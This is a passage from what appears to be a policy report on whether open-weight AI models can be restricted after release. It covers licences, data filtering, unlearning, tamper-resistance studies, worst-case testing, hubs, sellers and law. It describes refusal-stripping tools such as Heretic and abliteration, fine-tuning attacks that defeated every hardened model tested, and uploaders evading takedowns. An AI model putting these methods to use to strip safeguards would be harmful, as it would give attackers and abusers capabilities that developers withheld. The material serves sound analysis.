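The provider has almost no way to enforce the licence against the user who did the real damage. Even a clear ruling that copyright covers weights wouldn't help the provider identify that user. If the police identify the user through the victims' payments, they can bring a fraud case without relying on the licence.

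The developer would have even fewer grounds for enforcement if the model were under the MIT License or Apache 2.0. Priya could publish her uncensored version without breaching the licence. Tom would breach it if he deleted the required notices, but that is unrelated to what makes the file dangerous.

*Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* argues that when companies reach a model through cloud intermediaries, the licence may still apply in theory, but nobody can easily see whether they comply. Even a large company's use of an open-weight model may therefore go unnoticed for a while. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* gives two examples from March 2026. The coding company Cursor released a feature built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Both disputes were about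 credit and involved well-known companies, over which a licensor has the most leverage because they have reputations to protect.

### What developers have done so far

Developers write far more rules than they are known to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), written for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found 127 different restrictions in the use policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each. Bans on false information and on harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Only seven policies mentioned weapons explicitly, though a general ban on illegal activity might cover weapons too.

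Twelve of the 30 developers published the weights of their main models. By Klyman's classification, five of these put their restrictions in a licence, three in a separate policy, and four, including DeepSeek and Mistral, in their terms of service. Terms of service are a weak way to restrict the use of downloaded models, because someone who gets the weights from a hub may never use the developer's own service or accept its terms.

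Klyman reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. These figures come from the 2023 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and cover developers of both hosted and open-weight models. They measure only what companies disclosed, so some companies may have enforced their policies without saying so. The figures are also too old to describe current practice.

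Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious. Their example was image generators, whose licences generally forbid sexual images of people who haven't consented, though many people had made such images anyway.

No developer is yet known to have sued over harmful use of downloaded weights. The nearest case involves a hosted model. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with its chatbot. Tech Brew thought this was probably the first time an AI lab had sued a user over how they used its product. xAI could connect the alleged conduct to a customer of its service, which the developer of a downloaded model usually can't do.

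Developers have sent formal notices about open weights, with mixed results. Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright complaint to stop unofficial distribution of its first Llama model, rather than any particular harmful use. Because Meta alleged that most of the linked copies infringed in the same way, GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories at once, without a judge having to decide whether copyright covered the weights. But the model kept spreading, some of the people affected contested the complaints, and Meta eventually gave up.

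Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that in 2026 a firm representing Meta contacted Heretic, a project that makes software for stripping refusals from models. The project removed all its Llama derivatives. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the notice arrived by email and the project cleared every repository of weights under its control.

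This shows that a company can get results without winning a lawsuit, at least against people who run a public project and can't easily afford a court case, but it doesn't establish that Meta would have won. The project could remove only its own copies, and it had no need to remove altered versions of other developers' models.

Developers have reasons to send a letter but not sue. Many train their models on text from websites whose terms forbid it. If an AI company persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly, website owners could use that ruling against it. Henderson and Lemley think this partly explains why companies have been reluctant to sue. A developer that brought a copyright claim would also risk a ruling that copyright doesn't protect weights, which would make its future takedown notices much less persuasive.

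### Are use restrictions worth having?

The best argument for these licences is that most users aren't criminals. Klyman expects many people and companies to follow a clear policy even if enforcement is patchy. Companies that might otherwise end up using a model in a risky way have lawyers who read the terms. Cooley, for example, advises businesses to trace the licence history of any altered model they get through an intermediary. A business that follows this advice would probably avoid an uncensored Llama with no clear licence history, even if nobody would have sued.

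A legally doubtful term can still influence people. Large companies may comply because a lawsuit would be expensive even if they won, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which people felt they should keep to contracts that no court would enforce. The licences also spread shared expectations by applying one company's rules to many later models. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence.

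Licences can also cover conduct that US lawmakers can't easily ban. The First Amendment protects much hateful or misleading speech from government restriction, but a private company can make its users promise not to produce it. Henderson and Lemley see some value in this, but they worry about letting a handful of companies decide what everyone may do with a general-purpose technology. A blanket ban on medical uses, for instance, could prevent a lot of good.

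Critics' most practical complaint is that the restrictions only burden people who obey them. Tencent's Hunyuan licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A hospital in Seoul that respects the licence needs separate permission to use the model, but a fraudster there can download it anyway. Meta similarly doesn't license people and companies based in the EU to use the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, although they can use products that others have built with them.

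Bans on removing safeguards are unlikely to deter criminals who want an uncensored model, but they are a particular problem for safety researchers, who often need to remove safeguards to find out how a model behaves without them. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this kind of work.

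Some people object to any restriction on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accuses Meta of "open washing", or redefining the term for its own benefit, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. A commenter on the post wrote that open source "should mean unrestricted use". This is partly an argument about labels, and Meta could answer it by calling Llama something else. But businesses value licences they already understand, which may be one reason so many developers have chosen MIT or Apache 2.0.

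A use policy can also make a release look safer than it is. When a US government agency asked about open models in 2024, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. California's AI Transparency Act goes further by making certain licence terms a legal requirement. Developers must require licensees to preserve a hidden label in AI-generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label. Revoking the licence may achieve very little if it can't bind people who get the model from a licensee.

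Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, since a statute applies to everyone and has to go through a political process. A statute wouldn't make an anonymous user easier to find, but it would remove the need to prove that the user had agreed to any terms. Developers that keep their licences could still reduce the burden on honest users, most obviously by exempting good-faith safety research from their ban on removing safeguards.

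## Can limits be built into a model before its weights are released?

A licence or a separate filter cannot stop a determined downloader, so a limit meant to last after release has to be in the weights. Refusal training puts a limit there but does not remove the underlying knowledge.

Developers have tried to build limits deeper into the model in three ways. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Unlearning tries to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Tamper-resistance training aims to make later attempts to alter the model fail or leave it useless.

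### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that excluded certain biology. Their target was a set of fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods that experts had chosen as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, then checked the rest and removed only those that were about the target subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

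The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training documents. Models trained this way did no better than chance on the stand-in questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by the best methods applied after training, which typically fail within a few hundred adjustments. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid one of the other protections. This matters because honest users might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

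Retraining on 300 million tokens took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't many tokens, and that anyone able to do a little fine-tuning can probably do more. They think good data would be harder to get. The stand-in documents and their accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But if one person does this and publishes the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

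The models in the experiment were also modest in ability. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the stand-in questions, and none of the models was a finished chatbot. The original question set was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer got 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without reading them.

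### Giving the model the missing text

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well.

The researchers reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles certain subjects. Circuit-broken models often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than alone, but no combination withstood the researchers' strongest attack.

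How much this weakness matters depends on what the user already has. Someone with the right papers has less need for a model trained on them, though a model could still explain or connect them. A model that can search the web is more worrying, because the user doesn't have to know which papers to look for. The same weakness helps honest users, since a virology lab could give a filtered model its own papers and get useful work out of it.

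### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes a lot of harmless text, and a mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep.

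They measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, removing tokens caused about a 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. After training on multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects. When filtered models had to answer health questions in their own words, they sometimes gave absurd answers, including one that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

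Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because leading models are hundreds of times larger than these. Rathi and Radford could also teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions, despite the models' ignorance of medicine. Token-filtered models learned to do this about twice as reliably as unfiltered ones and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

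The 7,000 figure compares two ways of training a model from scratch. An attacker starts with a finished model that has already been trained on language and a good deal of biology, so the figure doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much computing power.

### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so a developer that discovers a problem in a finished model would have to train it again. This makes unlearning an attractive alternative. One common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays about the same.

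Knowledge removed by unlearning tends to come back quickly. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability after RMU, an unlearning method, took about a thirteenth of the fine-tuning text that it took after token filtering. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses the knowledge but leaves most of it in the model. Scale AI reports a related problem in AI models built for biology research, where supposedly missing knowledge can persist and people can recover it with common techniques. So a filtered model that fails a test may still contain knowledge that the test didn't detect.

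Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a kind of unlearning that runs throughout training. They removed the most medical fifth of the documents and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form:

- Ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)
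- Suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the model's error in predicting the next token, and ∇*L* for the direction in which that error increases fastest. The step size is η, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression.

The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

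| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the work by about 20 and did less damage than RMU to the model's knowledge of biology. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, roughly the length of 20 novels, and every method Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within their budget. They also don't know whether the trend continues in much larger models or applies to dangerous subjects.

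These figures seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens. The two studies used different models and filters, but much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles from a small amount of text by picking up their style and common vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about particular viruses. The question-answering test is therefore more relevant for judging misuse, though neither test shows whether a model could guide someone through real laboratory work.

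### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistance training is meant to protect a model against people who later fine-tune or edit it. In one well-known method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Other methods disturb the model's internal activity while training it to stay safe. If the defence works, an attacker ends up with a model that either still refuses or is too damaged to be useful.

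Developers have often reported that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the highest independently confirmed figure was several hundred steps.

Researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, including one trained with TAR. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. The limit mattered because some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to help.

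All 21 models failed. An automated judge scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied, and every model's worst result was above 0.74. The hardened versions resisted some attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever one works, as Young's edits of Gemma-4-31B also showed.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models still refused, not whether they lacked knowledge, so their results don't count against data filtering. The results are strong evidence that a developer shouldn't rely on its own tests of a tamper-resistant model. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point wants models tested for resistance to abliteration before any open release. Such tests would be useful for comparing models, but on current evidence no model would pass, so a developer that required a pass couldn't release any model openly.

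### Which harms each method suits

| | Data filtering | Unlearning | Tamper-resistance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer can apply it | Before the main training | After training | During or after safety training |
| Cost | Little computing power, but changing the filter later means training again | Low compared with training a new model | High for TAR, which is also difficult to run |
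| Effect on legitimate use | Weakens neighbouring subjects somewhat | Often weakens neighbouring subjects more | Can damage fluency and general ability |
| Did it hold against retraining? | Longest of the three, but not indefinitely | Usually not for long | Not in the independent tests |
| Best suited to | Specific facts, such as those about pathogens | The same facts, when retraining is too expensive | Refusals, if someone finds a version that works |

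Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of particular experimental results, which a model learns from a fairly small number of documents. A model can't easily work out from general principles which mutation made a virus spread through the air. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, a US company that publishes models, makes this argument but warns that a model that reasons well enough might work out some of what the filter removed. Experiments on small models can't show whether that would happen.

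Filtering training data is much less suited to preventing hacking. A developer could leave out malware and descriptions of known attacks, but finding a flaw in software mostly takes the ability to read code and notice mistakes, which programmers want a model to have. The skill that let GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, for instance, would also help a model repair it. None of the filtering experiments described here tried to remove hacking skill, so they don't show how much a filter would reduce it or how much it would weaken ordinary coding.

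Filtering also seems poor at changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. They suspect that a model needs some familiarity with abuse to recognise and avoid it, but doesn't need to know how to alter a virus to be harmless. By the same reasoning, a filter probably wouldn't do much to prevent manipulation, since persuading people relies on ordinary language.

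### Testing the worst case before release

If a developer can't stop people from altering a model, it can try altering the model first and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. It had delayed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately made the model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, which partly covers the case where a model looks up what it doesn't know. It trained another version to solve hacking contest problems. These tests simulate an attacker with OpenAI's training tools and expertise, which few real attackers would have.

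OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company first asked whether the altered model reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, a level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. The model did not, and it performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below that level. The company then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, but Wallace and colleagues still thought gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability available.

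OpenAI showed an early draft of the method to outside reviewers. One of them, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), reviewed how OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments. It didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether the weights should be published, which OpenAI decided itself.

In 2026 Thinking Machines followed a similar process for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested them, with FAR.AI covering weapons and hacking. The company also fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no more dangerous help than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to "add material risk". This fine-tuning test looks weaker than OpenAI's, because it removed the models' refusals but, as the company describes it, didn't train them to be better at causing harm.

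DeepSeek published a more general policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), when the company plans to publish a model, it will test that model without the safeguards that surround its hosted service. It rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

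| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | When DeepSeek can publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | After further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only with committee approval and a documented safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

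*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for L2 models, DeepSeek will also prefer safeguards that keep working after release and will consider releasing in stages. Much of the policy depends on the ethics committee. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee's members will come from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 程 also notes that nobody yet knows how the company will measure a safety margin.

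All three companies judged risk at least partly by comparison with models that people could already download, so each release raises the level that the next developer can match. Suppose GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at hacking. DeepSeek could then place a model slightly weaker at hacking in its lowest tier, even though the same model might have been in the top tier a year earlier. An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold or DeepSeek's red lines, doesn't change with each release. DeepSeek says it will record both a model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which could help if the committee acts on the cumulative figure.

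Worst-case tests also go out of date. A developer can test only with the training methods, data and search tools available at the time, but attackers can return to the same weights years later with better ones.

### Withholding, delaying and vetting

A developer that isn't satisfied with the tests can keep the weights private and reconsider later. Keeping them private denies people the benefits of running the model themselves and leaves more control with a few companies. Some of those companies sell hosted models, so they have a commercial reason to recommend caution about open ones.

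Anthropic is one of those companies. Its chief executive writes in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Thinking Machines, which does publish weights, also says that releasing them indiscriminately isn't safe. So the disagreement is largely about which models are safe to release, and there is no shared standard for deciding that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and proposes tying each model's openness to how safe its developer can show it to be.

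Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access in stages. Security teams would get a hosted version first, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and approved safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get a monitored hosted version before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. The company would benefit from this plan because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, but hosting does let developers watch for misuse and revoke access.

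Giving vetted people the weights is riskier than giving them an account, because one careless or dishonest recipient can pass on a copy. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved applicants in 2023, and unauthorized copies were circulating within weeks. A developer can reduce that risk by letting researchers work with the model on the developer's machines, though some experiments will be harder to do there.

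A delay gives defenders a head start only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Thinking Machines therefore wants models to move through the stages quickly, but it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to advance.

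## Who besides the developer can restrict a released model?

A released model usually reaches its user through other companies. Someone uploads it to a hub, someone else may alter or compress it, and the user runs it on a home or rented computer, or pays a company that already runs it. Any of these companies can refuse service under its own rules, without first winning the contract and copyright arguments a developer would face in court. But most of them see only part of what happens to the model.

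| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Where people can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, descriptions, accounts and download counts | Hosting and downloads | Another hub, direct sharing, or the same hub under a vaguer name |
| Code-hosting site | Programs for altering or running models | Hosting the program | Another site or an existing copy |
| Cloud company | Payment details, machine use and network connections | Rented hardware | A rival, or their own computer if the model is small |
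| Seller of model access | Every request and answer, if it chooses to look | Access to the model | Another seller or rented hardware |
| App store | The app and its description | A listing | A program from the maker's website |
| Payment firm | The seller and the transactions | Card payments | Another processor, cryptocurrency or a free service |

### Hugging Face's rules and practice

Hugging Face matters most because it hosts so many models, more than 3 million according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia, the chipmaker that Huang runs, agreed in September 2026 to buy the hub for $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes the alternatives as far less widely used. On one of them, ModelScope, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models.

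Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, because the person who did it may have had no such purpose. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) quotes another clause, which it associates with Australian users. The clause requires them to take appropriate steps, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If that duty were applied strictly and to everyone, it would be hard to reconcile with publishing a text model that never refuses.

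Hugging Face can remove a file or close an account, and ConductAtlas notes that the company can also act case by case on content that fits none of the listed categories. Its partner Protect AI scans files for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from the Australian online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan looks for code that would attack the downloader's computer, so a model that will write ransomware on request can pass it.

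In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions to download the files. Several models that other people had advertised for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. If the uploader's two versions were much alike, the removal affected how people could advertise such a model more than whether they could get one.

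Hugging Face has been inconsistent before. While Joe Biden was US president, it removed models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Biden were still available. One of the company's founders had justified a removal partly by citing a rule against impersonating people without their consent, which seems to cover both men.

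### Demos on the hub's own servers

Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, which are demonstration apps that people use in a browser. When these apps run on its servers, Hugging Face could screen requests and results, as the provider of a hosted model does.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these demos for the campaign group AI Forensics. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers also gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress the person, and seven complied.

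To find out what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise someone in a picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The researchers consider the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. It might also be too high, since some people who got an error probably reworded their request and tried again. The figure is still strong evidence that the missing safeguards matter in practice.

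*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service.

### Code sites, clouds and app stores

GitHub hosts Heretic, the program that automates abliteration. GitHub forbids using its site to directly support unlawful attacks, but it allows security tools that have both good and bad uses. A program that removes refusals doesn't attack anyone by itself. Taking Heretic down would mainly inconvenience newcomers, since anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is already working to keep it available in case platforms start removing abliterated models, according to WYSU.

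Cloud companies supply the hardware that large models need. They know who pays for a machine and what it connects to, and their terms generally forbid illegal use. But inspecting what customers compute would undermine the privacy that hospitals and banks pay for, so a cloud company may learn of a problem only when somebody complains of an attack from one of its machines. Companies that run the model for a customer handle the requests themselves and could notice more, but none of those that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch's researchers blocked the researchers' attacks on Firefox.

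App stores review apps but don't monitor the conversations people later have with them. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent prohibited material and let users report it. In April 2024 Apple removed several apps after journalists found ads promoting them as a way to make nude images of people without their consent. Reviewers have much less reason to object to a general program that loads whatever model the user chooses. App stores also have little power on desktop computers, where people can download a program like Ollama directly from its maker.

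### Companies that sell uncensored models

Most people can't run GLM-5.3 at home, but they can pay someone to run an uncensored version for them. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling one on 31 August 2026. It advertises help with offensive hacking that other models refuse. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company still does not allow text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

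The company says on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that business customers can set their own rules for which requests to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate. This is close to what Bianco wanted for security teams. But the customer decides what counts as misuse, so a dishonest customer can choose lenient rules. The company also advertises "zero retention by default", which is good for privacy, but a provider needs stored history to spot a harmful project split over many messages.

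Someone turned away by one seller can try another. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to many companies' models. By November 2026, a smaller service offered five, according to *RouterPlex prices five abliterated routes* (2026). The services are too different for these counts to show growth.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said policymakers should treat Abliteration's release as a wake-up call. He called it "alarming" that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Sellers would be easier to regulate than people who download models, because they have a business to lose and can check their customers. Shutting down the sellers wouldn't remove the weights from circulation, but a novice would then have to rent and manage servers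 to use the largest models.

### How payment firms changed Civitai

In 2025, payment firms brought about the removal of models from Civitai, a site where people share image models and pay to generate pictures. This removal was far larger than the one Hugging Face made in October 2026. Many of Civitai's models were small add-ons that teach an image generator to reproduce a particular person's face and body.

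Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. The site still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. This affected both new memberships and purchases of its currency.

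That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment pressure and new laws, and deleted at least 50,000 of them. In July a rival site, Tensor.Art, said it was temporarily restricting pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai's users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, often under names like "Test model". Users had built a separate website that matched each old Civitai page to its new copy, and had shared a program that transferred models in batches.

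The 5,000 are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, although people were still uploading more and some copies were probably private. So the ban seems to have reduced what was publicly available, at least at first. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find the disguised copies, but anyone who knew about the other website could find them easily.

For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer's journalists then sent Hugging Face the addresses of models that appeared to break its rules. The company removed some but not others, and it didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. It could also have searched for exact copies, whatever their names, by using file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Civitai had already recorded a hash for each file, and the archivists' website let people search by it. An uploader can defeat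 this check by changing the file slightly, but that takes more effort than changing its name.

Pressure from payment companies works on sites that need to sell something, so it does little about free downloads. It can also harm lawful businesses. In 404 Media's reporting on the payment company Stripe, an adult-industry trade association said that nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses it had surveyed reported being banned by Stripe. The association was surprised that Stripe apparently tolerated non-consensual material.

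### Gated downloads

A developer can gate a model on a hub, so that users have to log in, accept the terms and sometimes wait for approval before they can download it. Gating gives the developer a list of account names and evidence that the account holders agreed to the licence. It can also keep out people who would rather not identify themselves.

A gate protects only the copy behind it. Anyone who passes through it can repost the file, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that these reposts don't necessarily require a login, so users can avoid having their downloads tracked. If each of 1,000 approved users has a 0.5% chance of reposting the model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

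1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

With 20 users it is about 10%. A gate can therefore be useful for a small research trial, but it can't contain a popular release like Meta's first Llama model for long.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. As Cooley explains, providers of open-source models don't have to supply certain technical documents or give information to businesses that build on the model. Open-source providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

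A model with downloadable weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it, so Llama's restrictions probably disqualify it. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks even if they give the weights away.

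People who modify a model usually don't have these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Abliteration removes a model's main safeguard with a small edit that can take minutes on an ordinary computer, so it falls far below the threshold. A threshold based on computing power may still suit companies that substantially retrain a model.

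The EU has also moved to ban AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the EU's member governments. It could affect hubs and image tools much more directly than the duties on general-purpose models do, but it doesn't cover a text model that helps with hacking.

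### What American law requires

In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary safety check for new models but exempted open ones. Federal policy has tightened since then. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

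The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would. All four were still proposals in early December. The power to block a model would be most useful before its release, because people would already have copies by the time of a later order, the same problem a developer faces if it changes its mind.

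Congress is also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general ban on Chinese models as of October, but some restrictions on government purchases.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish safety information and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights. The law wasn't aimed at people who download a finished model and remove its refusals.

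Ordinary criminal law covers what anyone does with a released model. Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes whether the model's licence is MIT or Meta's, and whether or not the model refused the request. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but does not regulate the models that produce them.

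Prosecuting someone for publishing an uncensored model is harder, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that the publisher knew about or intended a crime. Advertising the model for ransomware would help show that, but calling it "unrestricted" probably wouldn't. Hubs, sellers and payment firms can help investigators even if they never block anything, because a court can order them to hand over account and payment records.

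### Should hubs remove uncensored models?

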